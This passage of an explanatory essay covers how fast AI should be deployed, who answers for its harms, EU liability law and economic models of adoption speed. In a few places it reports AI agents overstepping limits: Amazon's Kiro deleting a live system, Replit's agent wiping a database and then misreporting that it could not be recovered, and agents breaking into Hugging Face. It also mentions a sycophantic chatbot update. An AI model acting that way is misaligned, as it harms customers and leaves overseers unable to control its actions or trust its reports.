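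An error budget slows some launches, but only after things have gone wrong. It also replaces an argument about each launch with a rule that managers accepted beforehand. A similar budget could perhaps cover harmful answers to distressed users. However, Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work mainly because reliability engineers persuaded managers to commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, despite the short-term pressure to launch. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long run, they argue that the limit has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

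Technologists who think market incentives are enough point to quick corrections such as OpenAI's handling of the flattering update. The company changed course within days of the launch and published the reasons within a week. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found its first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)). Supporters of fast deployment can reasonably add that the company learned of the problem from real use after its own tests had missed it.

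Many of the people who disliked the flattering chatbot were OpenAI's customers, who could complain or leave. The Grok case went differently, and one likely reason is that the women and girls in the images were mostly not users of the tool. The users who made the images were getting what they wanted. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and a company has little commercial reason to reduce it until a court, a regulator or public anger makes it expensive. People in a mental health crisis are customers, but they may be attached to the chatbot that is harming them, so complaints tend to come late and from their families.

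Financial penalties that make the harm expensive would address the cause directly. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, so 10,000 proven violations would cost Musk's companies $25 million. But the state sued almost eleven months after the image tools became available to everyone, and by then users had made the pictures. A slower rollout would have been a cruder way to limit the damage. If xAI had given the tools to only 1% of users at first, those users might have made tens of thousands of images instead of millions before anyone intervened. But a company that wanted growth would have had little reason to stop at 1%, so someone else would have had to enforce the limit.

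## Why responsibility lags behind deployment

A fine or a lawsuit can change a company's incentives only if someone has established who is responsible for the harm. Premise 3 of the argument for slower deployment is that AI spreads faster than norms, laws and institutions can establish this responsibility. One possible reason is that it may be hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision at all, in which case a few extra years would not obviously help. The other is that the answer may be clear enough, but legislatures and courts take years to put it into effect.

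### Blame, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility" to mean three things, and one is often present without the others. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers think it has at least three conditions: the person helped cause the outcome, could have known it might follow, and was free to act differently. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and remedy any harm it caused. Liability is a legal duty to compensate.

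The maker of a kettle that explodes can be liable even if nobody at the factory was careless, because product law in many countries doesn't require fault. A minister may have to explain to parliament an error made by an official they have never met. The minister is then accountable for the error but hardly to blame for it. An engineer who ignored a warning may deserve blame but owe the victim nothing, because the employer pays.

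*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires someone who must answer to a "forum" that can question them, judge the answer and perhaps impose a penalty. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the injured person. The question "Who is responsible for AI?" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the harm, the forum and what that forum may demand.

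### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argued that learning machines break the link between control and responsibility. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual knows what to expect and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning during use no longer behaves as any manual specifies.

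One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that analyses traffic and adjusts itself by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. Any system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame. He argues that society can either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

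Matthias's argument is weaker for today's language models than it first appears. Their output is hard to predict, but most have weights that stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test each version before releasing it. He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. This concedes a lot, because the manufacturer knows when it sells the system that some executive will miss a meeting, even though nobody can foresee which one.

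Matthias dismisses statistics about how well the lifts perform overall, because they do not settle who is responsible for one failure. He may be right about blame, but an insurer can use such statistics to set a premium, and under product law a court can often order compensation without finding that anyone foresaw the accident. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. If one separates them, a victim can be compensated even when no one can be blamed.

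### One wrongful refusal of credit

It can also happen that no one takes responsibility for a harm even though everyone involved had some control. Suppose a nurse asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank scores applicants with a model it bought from a software company, which trained it on records of old loans. In those records, people who had gone several months without a salary defaulted more often. The nurse had no salary for five months because she was on unpaid parental leave, and she lived on her savings. She scores 580, below the bank's cut-off of 600, and a clerk confirms the refusal.

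The developer can say that the model predicts defaults well on average and that the bank chose the cut-off. The bank can say that it bought a tested product and had an employee check the result. The clerk saw a score and a code, with no sign that parental leave was involved. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) discusses such loans and points out that a computer cannot take account of information it has no input for. A human adviser could have asked about the missing months, but might also have been prejudiced.

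In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, which is that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to find the one who should answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of earlier accidents. They found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others.

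Nissenbaum named three other barriers, which Cooper and colleagues updated for machine learning. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies keep ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it. All three are easy to recognise in the AI industry. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to the notice telling ChatGPT users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The notice is true and probably useful, but it leaves the checking to the person least able to do it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan goes further and leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

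If the nurse complains, the bank's records will show that a clerk approved the refusal, and the clerk may become a moral crumple zone, as the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives an older example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began.

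The clerk is in a similar position, with 120 applications to handle in an eight-hour day, or four minutes for each. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that real oversight requires a reviewer who knows why the system proposes a step and which data it used, has time to think, and has a power to refuse that is built into the system. They say most companies provide "a checkbox". The clerk formally has the power to refuse but lacks the information and the time.

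They also describe an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that tracks costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That explanation has some basis, since people set permissions. But Amazon required two people to approve such changes when humans made them and had never extended the rule to agents. An engineer working on one fault could hardly be expected to change that policy.

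The nurse's loss is also too small for a lawsuit. If another lender charges three percentage points more, and she repays the whole sum after two years, the refusal costs her €600. If the same pattern in the data wrongly excludes 5,000 people, they lose €3 million in total, but no one loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Assigning duties in advance

Many lawyers and philosophers reply that deciding beforehand who will be accountable can close such gaps. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable person need not be the one who directly caused the harm. A law can hold someone accountable because they can pay, can explain the decision, or hold a senior post. In the nurse's case, it could require the bank to give her the real reason for the refusal, name an employee who can reverse it, and pay for her loss if it was wrong. She would deal only with the bank, which could then recover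 the money from the developer if the model was at fault.

Some of this is already law. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, whatever method the lender used. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to human review of many important decisions that a computer makes alone, though it may not cover the nurse's case because a clerk spent four minutes on it.

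Courts can sometimes settle who is responsible without a new law. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani stress that the case was simple, with one victim, one false statement and a suitable tribunal. They think these conditions rarely occur together.

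Assigning duties has its own weaknesses. A bank may give the nurse a reason without understanding why the model weighs it so heavily. Compensation does not satisfy someone who wants to know who treated them unfairly. And if the law names an official who has no staff and no power to stop a system, it only shifts the blame from lower-paid workers to someone who also cannot prevent the harm.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models is meant to avoid this last problem. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer that signs must assign people to oversee risk, own it, monitor it, and independently check that the other three roles are working. It must also give these people money, staff, information and computing power. The code covers large-scale risks from a model, so it wouldn't help the nurse,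 but a bank could copy the arrangement.

The reply seems right for most of the harms AI does today. A legislature could decide next month to hold banks responsible for their scoring models, and no philosophical problem would prevent it. Why such decisions take so long still needs explaining.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Part of the delay is procedural, because legislators must draft laws, negotiate them and give companies time to adapt. Part of it comes from inexperience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than expected. Hardly anyone had dealt with a worm at the time, so it was unclear whether the programmer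 had been negligent, but a programmer today could not plead inexperience.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a further difficulty. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, hardly anyone could have predicted what cars would do to cities, and by 1960 millions of people had bought houses they could reach only by car. Harris and Raskin's worry about entanglement is about this later stage.

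The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a rule made too early may be ineffective and hard to get rid of. The EU's AI Act shows how easily early rules can miss later developments. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with rules for particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

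These two ideas have different implications for timing. If the pacing problem is the only difficulty, slower deployment helps at any stage, provided that legislators keep working. Suppose a law takes four years. If the number of people using a system doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large when the law arrives as when work on it began. If it grows by 50% a year, it will be about five times as large. Slower growth means fewer people are exposed before the law arrives, even though the law takes just as long.

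Collingridge's dilemma gives less support to an early pause, because people learn little about the harms of a system nobody is using. A pause is useful during the fairly short period after the first harms appear and before people depend on the system. Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies easy to change. A bank could do this by keeping enough loan officers during the first year that it could switch the model off if it had to.

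### How long the law has taken

The lag can be measured, although the result depends on when one starts the clock.

| Measure | Starting point | When it takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | June 2019, first widely known app | 2 December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | April 2021, proposal | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
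| EU Product Liability Directive | September 2022, proposal | 9 December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
| EU AI Liability Directive | September 2022, proposal | Never; withdrawn in 2025 | – |
| California's suit against OpenAI | July 2026, attack on Hugging Face | Filed 16 November 2026, no judgment yet | 4 months to filing |

The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the EU's ban on apps that make fake nude pictures had begun to apply this December. Counting from the images that X's users made with Grok, the EU took only about a year. Legislators can evidently act quickly once a scandal draws attention, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from a lack of interest rather than from the time it takes to write a law.

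The amendment to the AI Act that introduced the ban also postponed other duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so the nurse's bank will have to assign oversight of the model to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which the clerk lacks. This duty was due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

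That is a sensible reason not to enforce the duties yet. But the EU delayed only the duties, so banks and employers could keep deploying the systems. The episode supports premise 3, that responsibility lags. It also casts doubt on premise 4, that institutions would use extra time to catch up, because the EU gave the extra time to the companies.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people sue over harm from AI where national law requires them to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament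 called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the amendment, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address compensation, because the Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, and fines go to the state rather than to the person the system harmed.

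The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation without proof of fault. It counts software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* prints the relevant passages). According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a claimant can ask to see the manufacturer's evidence, and a court may accept that a defect was likely if it is excessively difficult to prove. A company that pays can recover money from others who were liable, so the victim does not have to work out how responsibility is divided among them.

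The directive will not help the nurse, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, but not a refused loan. European families with claims like those against OpenAI over suicides might be able to use it, but only for products that companies put on the market from 9 December. Courts will have to decide when an update makes an old chatbot count as a new product.

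Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In June 2026 only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Around the same time, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary as finished. Croatia passed its law later that month. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Austria published a draft on 23 October, and Bulgaria's had still not reached parliament on 27 November. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a company. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively, which would help people injured in the meantime.

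California acted much faster, suing OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can start this quickly because it doesn't require a new statute, but it may take years to finish. *Mobley v. Workday*, the case about hiring filters, began in February 2023 and is still undecided. If OpenAI responds that the attack was not foreseeable because nobody could have predicted what its agents would do, the court will have to address Matthias's argument.

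### Have institutions already slowed adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is changing faster than institutions can adapt. They argue that it will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing methods and building products from a third, slow stage, in which people and organisations change how they work. They think this stage is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators and professions insist on caution. If they are right, much of the delay that critics call for is already happening.

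One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The number of users has grown a lot since then. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users alone more than doubled between April 2025 and September 2026. Adoption is uneven, above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

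None of these figures disproves the theory, because a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe. Organisations have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that the share of American firms using AI rose quickly, from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, and it has probably risen since. But a count of firms is also a poor measure of what AI systems are allowed to do. Amazon counts as only one firm in such a survey, even though it gave an agent enough power to delete a live service.

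Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about places such as hospitals, where a doctor, a board and a regulator already have duties that govern how a new tool is used. Their account fits consumer chatbots poorly, since a teenager can start using one in a minute without anyone's approval. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where there is no institution between the developer and the user. Credit falls between these cases, because banks have regulators but can buy a scoring model without asking each applicant.

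Their theory also depends on institutions continuing to require caution. If a government removes or postpones the rules that slow adoption in risky fields, it weakens the evidence that no further slowing is necessary. Someone who accepts the theory has reason to oppose a general slowdown but also to keep the existing checks.

### Signs that responsibility has caught up

"Until responsibility catches up" is too vague as a condition for expanding deployment, because an opponent of AI could always say that it has not happened yet. The condition becomes usable if people can check whether a particular application meets it. For lending, they could start by asking whether the bank can give a rejected applicant the name of someone with the authority and time to reverse the decision.

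Gaps in incident reporting are another sign that responsibility lags behind deployment. The public databases depend on journalists, who would never notice the nurse's case, so banks would have to report wrongful refusals themselves, along with the total number of decisions. Reports on agents should draw on records that software makes automatically at the time, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Medsker and Virmani describe an agent from the coding company Replit that wiped a customer's database in 2025 and then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

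Many places offer a route of appeal on paper, so it is better to judge appeals by their results. If a bank refuses 10,000 people and reverses none of the refusals on appeal, either its model is remarkably good or its appeals process doesn't correct mistakes. An independent reviewer could find out which by re-examining 200 randomly chosen refusals. A similar test for compensation is whether people with small losses receive any money and how long it takes. The Product Liability Directive won't cover purely financial harm even when every member state has adopted it, so compensation for that harm depends on other laws.

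The remaining sign is a regulator with enough experts, access to companies' records and the power to stop a use. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports growing doubts about whether European regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. One test of its ability to act is whether it reaches a decision while the models involved are still in use.

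## How fast to deploy when harms are still being discovered

Nobody knows all the harms of a new system when it launches, so whoever sets the pace of deployment has to weigh benefits that waiting would certainly delay against harms that may not exist. Economists have built several models of this choice, and the optimal pace in them ranges from adopting AI at once to adopting it over half a century. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about whether people can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful, and how people discover the harm.

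### A two-year example

Suppose an education ministry is considering an AI tutor for every secondary school, and the tutor will be obsolete in two years. The tutor has an 80% chance of being good, in which case full use is worth €10 million a year. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, because pupils who rely on it stop learning to work things out for themselves, and full use then does €30 million of net damage a year. On average, a year of full use is worth €2 million (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30).

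The table gives the ministry's options in millions of euros. In the first four rows, a school that adopts the tutor cannot go back, perhaps because it has dismissed teachers. In the last row, it can go back after a year.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 if good | Year 2 if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere now | +2 | +10 | −30 | 2 + 8 − 6 = +4 |
| Wait a year, and time alone reveals the truth | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 + 8 − 0 = +8 |
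| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 0 | +10 | −30 | 0 + 8 − 6 = +2 |
| Pilot in 10% of schools, which reveals the truth | +0.2 | +10 | −3 | 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = +7.6 |
| Deploy everywhere now, with a way back | +2 | +10 | 0 | 2 + 8 − 0 = +10 |

When schools cannot reverse the decision to adopt a tutor, waiting is the best choice if they will learn whether it is harmful anyway, for instance because a long study of a similar tutor abroad is about to end, and the worst choice if they will not. The pilot is worth nearly as much as waiting for a study that does finish, and it does not depend on somebody else finishing one.

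If deployment is reversible, meaning only that schools can stop using the tutor, full deployment becomes better than a pilot. The ministry gets the first year's +2, learns from full use whether the tutor is harmful, and drops it if so. A pilot would be worth less, 0.2 + 8 = +8.2, because 90% of schools would go without a probably useful tutor for a year. Stopping would not restore any learning pupils lost in the first year, but the +2 already includes that loss.

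### What changes the ranking

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. If s is the chance that schools can't go back to teaching without the tutor, deploying everywhere now is worth €(10 − 6s) million and the pilot is worth €(8.2 − 0.6s) million. The ministry should therefore deploy at once if s is below one third and run the pilot if s is above it. It can also lower s by keeping enough teachers to run lessons without the tutor. This raises the value of immediate deployment by up to €6 million, and is worth doing if it costs less than the value it adds.

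The ranking also depends on the chance of harm. If deployment can't be reversed, deploying now beats both the pilot and the better kind of waiting when that chance is below about 14%. At 10%, deploying now is worth +12 and the pilot +9.3. At 20%, deploying now is worth +4 and the pilot +7.6. Two people may therefore disagree about whether to slow down only because one puts the chance of harm at 10% and the other at 20%, and nobody can measure that difference for a new system. The size of the harm also matters. If a harmful tutor did less than €20 million of damage a year instead of €30 million, deploying now would be the best option even if it couldn't be reversed.

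A pilot is valuable only for what it reveals. If it has a chance q of exposing a harmful tutor, it is worth 2.2 + 5.4q, which is more than deploying now only when q is above one third. Waiting a year is worth 2 + 6r, where r is the chance of learning during that year whether the tutor is harmful, so r must also be above one third for waiting to be better than deploying now. A delay during which nobody is investigating is therefore hard to defend on these grounds.

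Two years is a short life for a technology, and the case for learning its effects before deploying it is stronger when it lasts longer. If the tutor lasted ten years and schools could not stop using it, deploying now would be worth 10 × 2 = +20, while waiting a year to learn its effects would be worth 9 × 8 = +72. If schools could stop using it, deploying now would still be worth slightly more than waiting, at 2 + 72 = +74.

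### Slow adoption when damage is irreversible

Acemoglu had earlier helped build the best-known economic case for slower deployment, though he did not ask for it in his response to the Pope. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. One of the paper's examples is schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are part of secondary education, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

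Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the present value of all future damage. Sectors that would suffer little damage switch early, while those that would suffer more wait until μ has fallen.

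In a simulation, Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20%, λ at 5% a year and η at one half, with damage of one to five times a sector's output. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and takes about 40 years to reach every sector, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Learning is slow under these assumptions. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the belief that one is possible only from 20% to about 8%.

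Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The simulation discounts the future at 4% a year, so a net loss of €2 million a year that grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about €143 million. If the loss grows by 3.8%, its present value is 2/(0.04 − 0.038), or €1 billion. The technology's benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them. When damage is small relative to output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

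The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not advice. The simulated technology starts out no better than the old one and pulls ahead by only 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first. Delaying a tool that already halves the time a translator needs sacrifices much more. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

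Their argument about companies depends less on those numbers. A company that pays for only part of the damage adopts too early. In the ministry's example, the harmful tutor does €40 million of damage and produces €10 million of benefit, for a net of −30. A company that collects the benefit but pays for only €10 million of the damage breaks even if the tutor is harmful, and expects +8 a year overall. It would deploy everywhere now and expect +16, although the expected gain for society is +4 and waiting would be better for society.

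Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social network may profit from AI-made disinformation that is ruinous for democracy, so the most dangerous use may come first. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but it would require the government to know a lot about each one. A uniform tax slows every sector without changing the order. A simpler rule lets low-damage sectors adopt AI when they choose and bars the rest until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, this rule always improves on doing nothing if companies in every sector bear only part of the damage. The rule resembles the list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act and fits Leo's call for selective delay.

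### Learning about harm through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that time alone reveals harm. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only when people use the system. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well for a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial and changes people's behaviour once millions use it.

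Gans's model has two periods, like the ministry's example. If the system is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of people using it. When use is reversible, the best choice is full adoption or none, because wider use brings both more benefit and more information. Full adoption can be right even for someone who expects harm on balance. At a 35% chance of harm, the tutor's first year is worth −4 on average, but the second is worth +6.5 because the ministry keeps the tutor only if it is good.

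Gans also finds a reason for caution when use is irreversible. But under his assumption about learning, small pilots reveal little. A pilot in 10% of schools has only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful tutor, so the ministry usually learns nothing and expands. The pilot is worth 2.2 + 5.4 × 0.1 = +2.74, less than the +4 from deploying now. The best plan is to start with two thirds of schools, worth about +4.67.

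The possibility of learning therefore makes an optimist deploy more slowly and a pessimist more willing to deploy. A ministry that put the chance of harm at 26% would never adopt an irreversible tutor if it couldn't learn from the rollout. If it could, starting in a little under half of schools would be worth about +1.4. The summary of *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, goes too far in stating that real-world learning leaves "no reason to delay", because that is true only when adoption can be reversed.

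This result depends heavily on the assumption that a small trial reveals little. Gans set the chance of detection equal to the share in use because it keeps the algebra simple. But a trial in 10% of a large country's schools would involve hundreds of thousands of pupils, far more than researchers need to find a large effect on exam results. For harms of that kind, the ministry's original +7.6 is closer to the truth than +2.74.

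### Adaptive speed limits

Some evidence comes from wider use and some from the passage of time, and a regulator may not know in advance which will matter. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model both kinds of evidence together. In their model, a single company chooses, in each period t, a level l at which to deploy or develop a technology. The level can rise or stay the same but never fall. The technology is either good or bad, and society's payoff rises with l if it is good and falls with l if it is bad.

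The company's payoff gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society's does, either because the company captures much of the benefit or because others suffer much of the harm. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, and perhaps much more.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap, L(t), on how widely the company may deploy by period t. The company pays no penalty up to the cap and an infinite one beyond it, which amounts to a ban. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself using only its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. For the tutor, it might allow 10% of schools in the first year. If the results are good, the cap rises, perhaps to 40%. If they are bad, it stays at 10% rather than falling, because schools that have adopted the tutor cannot give it up.

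They prove in their first theorem that no other policy, including taxes and fixed caps, gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however far it discounts the harm. The proof starts with a company that knows only what the regulator knows. In that case, the regulator cannot do better than if it ran the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.

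Under the cap, a company's private knowledge never makes things worse. Suppose the company stops at 4% of schools when the cap allows 10%. It must have seen something worrying, or expect to learn something by waiting. Since society minds the harm more than the company does, society should welcome any restraint that the company finds worthwhile. The regulator does not need to know the company's reasons, as long as it does not push the company to expand further.

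The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other policies offer the same guarantee, including some that pay the company for reaching the cap, but a regulator would later want to cancel those payments because they encourage a company with bad news to carry on. A policy that the regulator has no reason to abandon is useful in politics, where it is easy to promise to be strict in three years' time.

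The guarantee is only that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator ran the technology, and a poorly informed regulator might run it badly. The model also assumes that the company is worse off if the technology is bad. If the company instead profits from the harm, as Virginia says Musk's companies did from Grok's images, it will always go up to the cap, and society gains nothing from what the company knows.

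Other economics papers recommend similar policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), used a worst-case analysis to support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology within limits. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release a system at once or test it in a sandbox, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone do not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each developer expects.

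### Buying time for safeguards

Critics of deployment also want time for laws and institutions to catch up. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one at a rate that stays the same or falls as use widens. Their two theorems still hold, with a cap adjusted for this rate.

In the ministry's example, the choice between waiting and deploying now can depend on how wider use affects the chance of repairing a harm. Suppose waiting reveals nothing, but there is a 50% chance that during the year someone finds a way to make a harmful tutor harmless, say through rules on when pupils may use it. The chance of harm in the second year falls to 10%, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6. If full use makes the repair impossible, deploying now is worth +4, so waiting is better. If the repair would be found just as quickly with every school using the tutor, deploying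 now is worth 2 + 6 = +8.

Delaying deployment to add safeguards therefore makes sense either when the harm in the meantime outweighs the benefit or when wide use makes the safeguards harder to introduce, which Harris and Raskin call entanglement. Even then, the safeguards must be likely enough to arrive. In this example, waiting is better than an irreversible launch only if the chance of a repair during the year is above 25%. The EU has postponed duties while deployment continued, which is a reason to doubt some estimates of that chance.

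A recent model of AI development has the same weak point. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, safety research must reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17 months even if all computing power is devoted to it, and the deadline allows 30 months for all the work, including safety research. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, or how productive parliaments are.

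### What the models leave out

None of the three main models includes companies competing for the same customers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume one company per sector, Gans assumes a planner who decides for everybody, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a single company. If four companies could each deploy in 10% of schools, they could reach up to 40% in total, so a regulator would have to divide one cap among them. Companies would also be tempted to let a rival run the risky first trial and then copy what worked.

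Enforcement is equally weak. No penalty is infinite, and a large company may treat a finite one as a business expense. The models also describe deployment by a single number, whereas real deployment grows in users, range of uses and autonomy. If a regulator caps only the number of users, a company can stay within the cap and let the system do more without human approval. Users are easy to count, at least while the model runs on the developer's computers, but autonomy is harder to measure. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under various rules for pacing development. For a ceiling on risk, the regulator would have to observe the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors. For many harms, no such assessment exists.

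Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the question of who should set the limits to democratic debate. OpenAI has said it will argue for international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, but these would not settle how fast a school or bank should adopt AI. The people who set the limits will also disagree about the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that the 2023 calls for a pause now looked premature. The families suing OpenAI would dispute the claim about harm, and the attack on Hugging Face came a month later.

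A net total hides who gains and who loses. A harmful tutor might still help nine pupils in ten, for a gain of €9 million a year, and do €39 million of damage to the rest, who have learning difficulties. The total is the same −€30 million, but most parents would be satisfied and user surveys would look excellent. A tutor that is "good" on average can also harm a tenth of its pupils, and the models don't cover whether anyone compensates them.

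### Does only wide use reveal the real problems?

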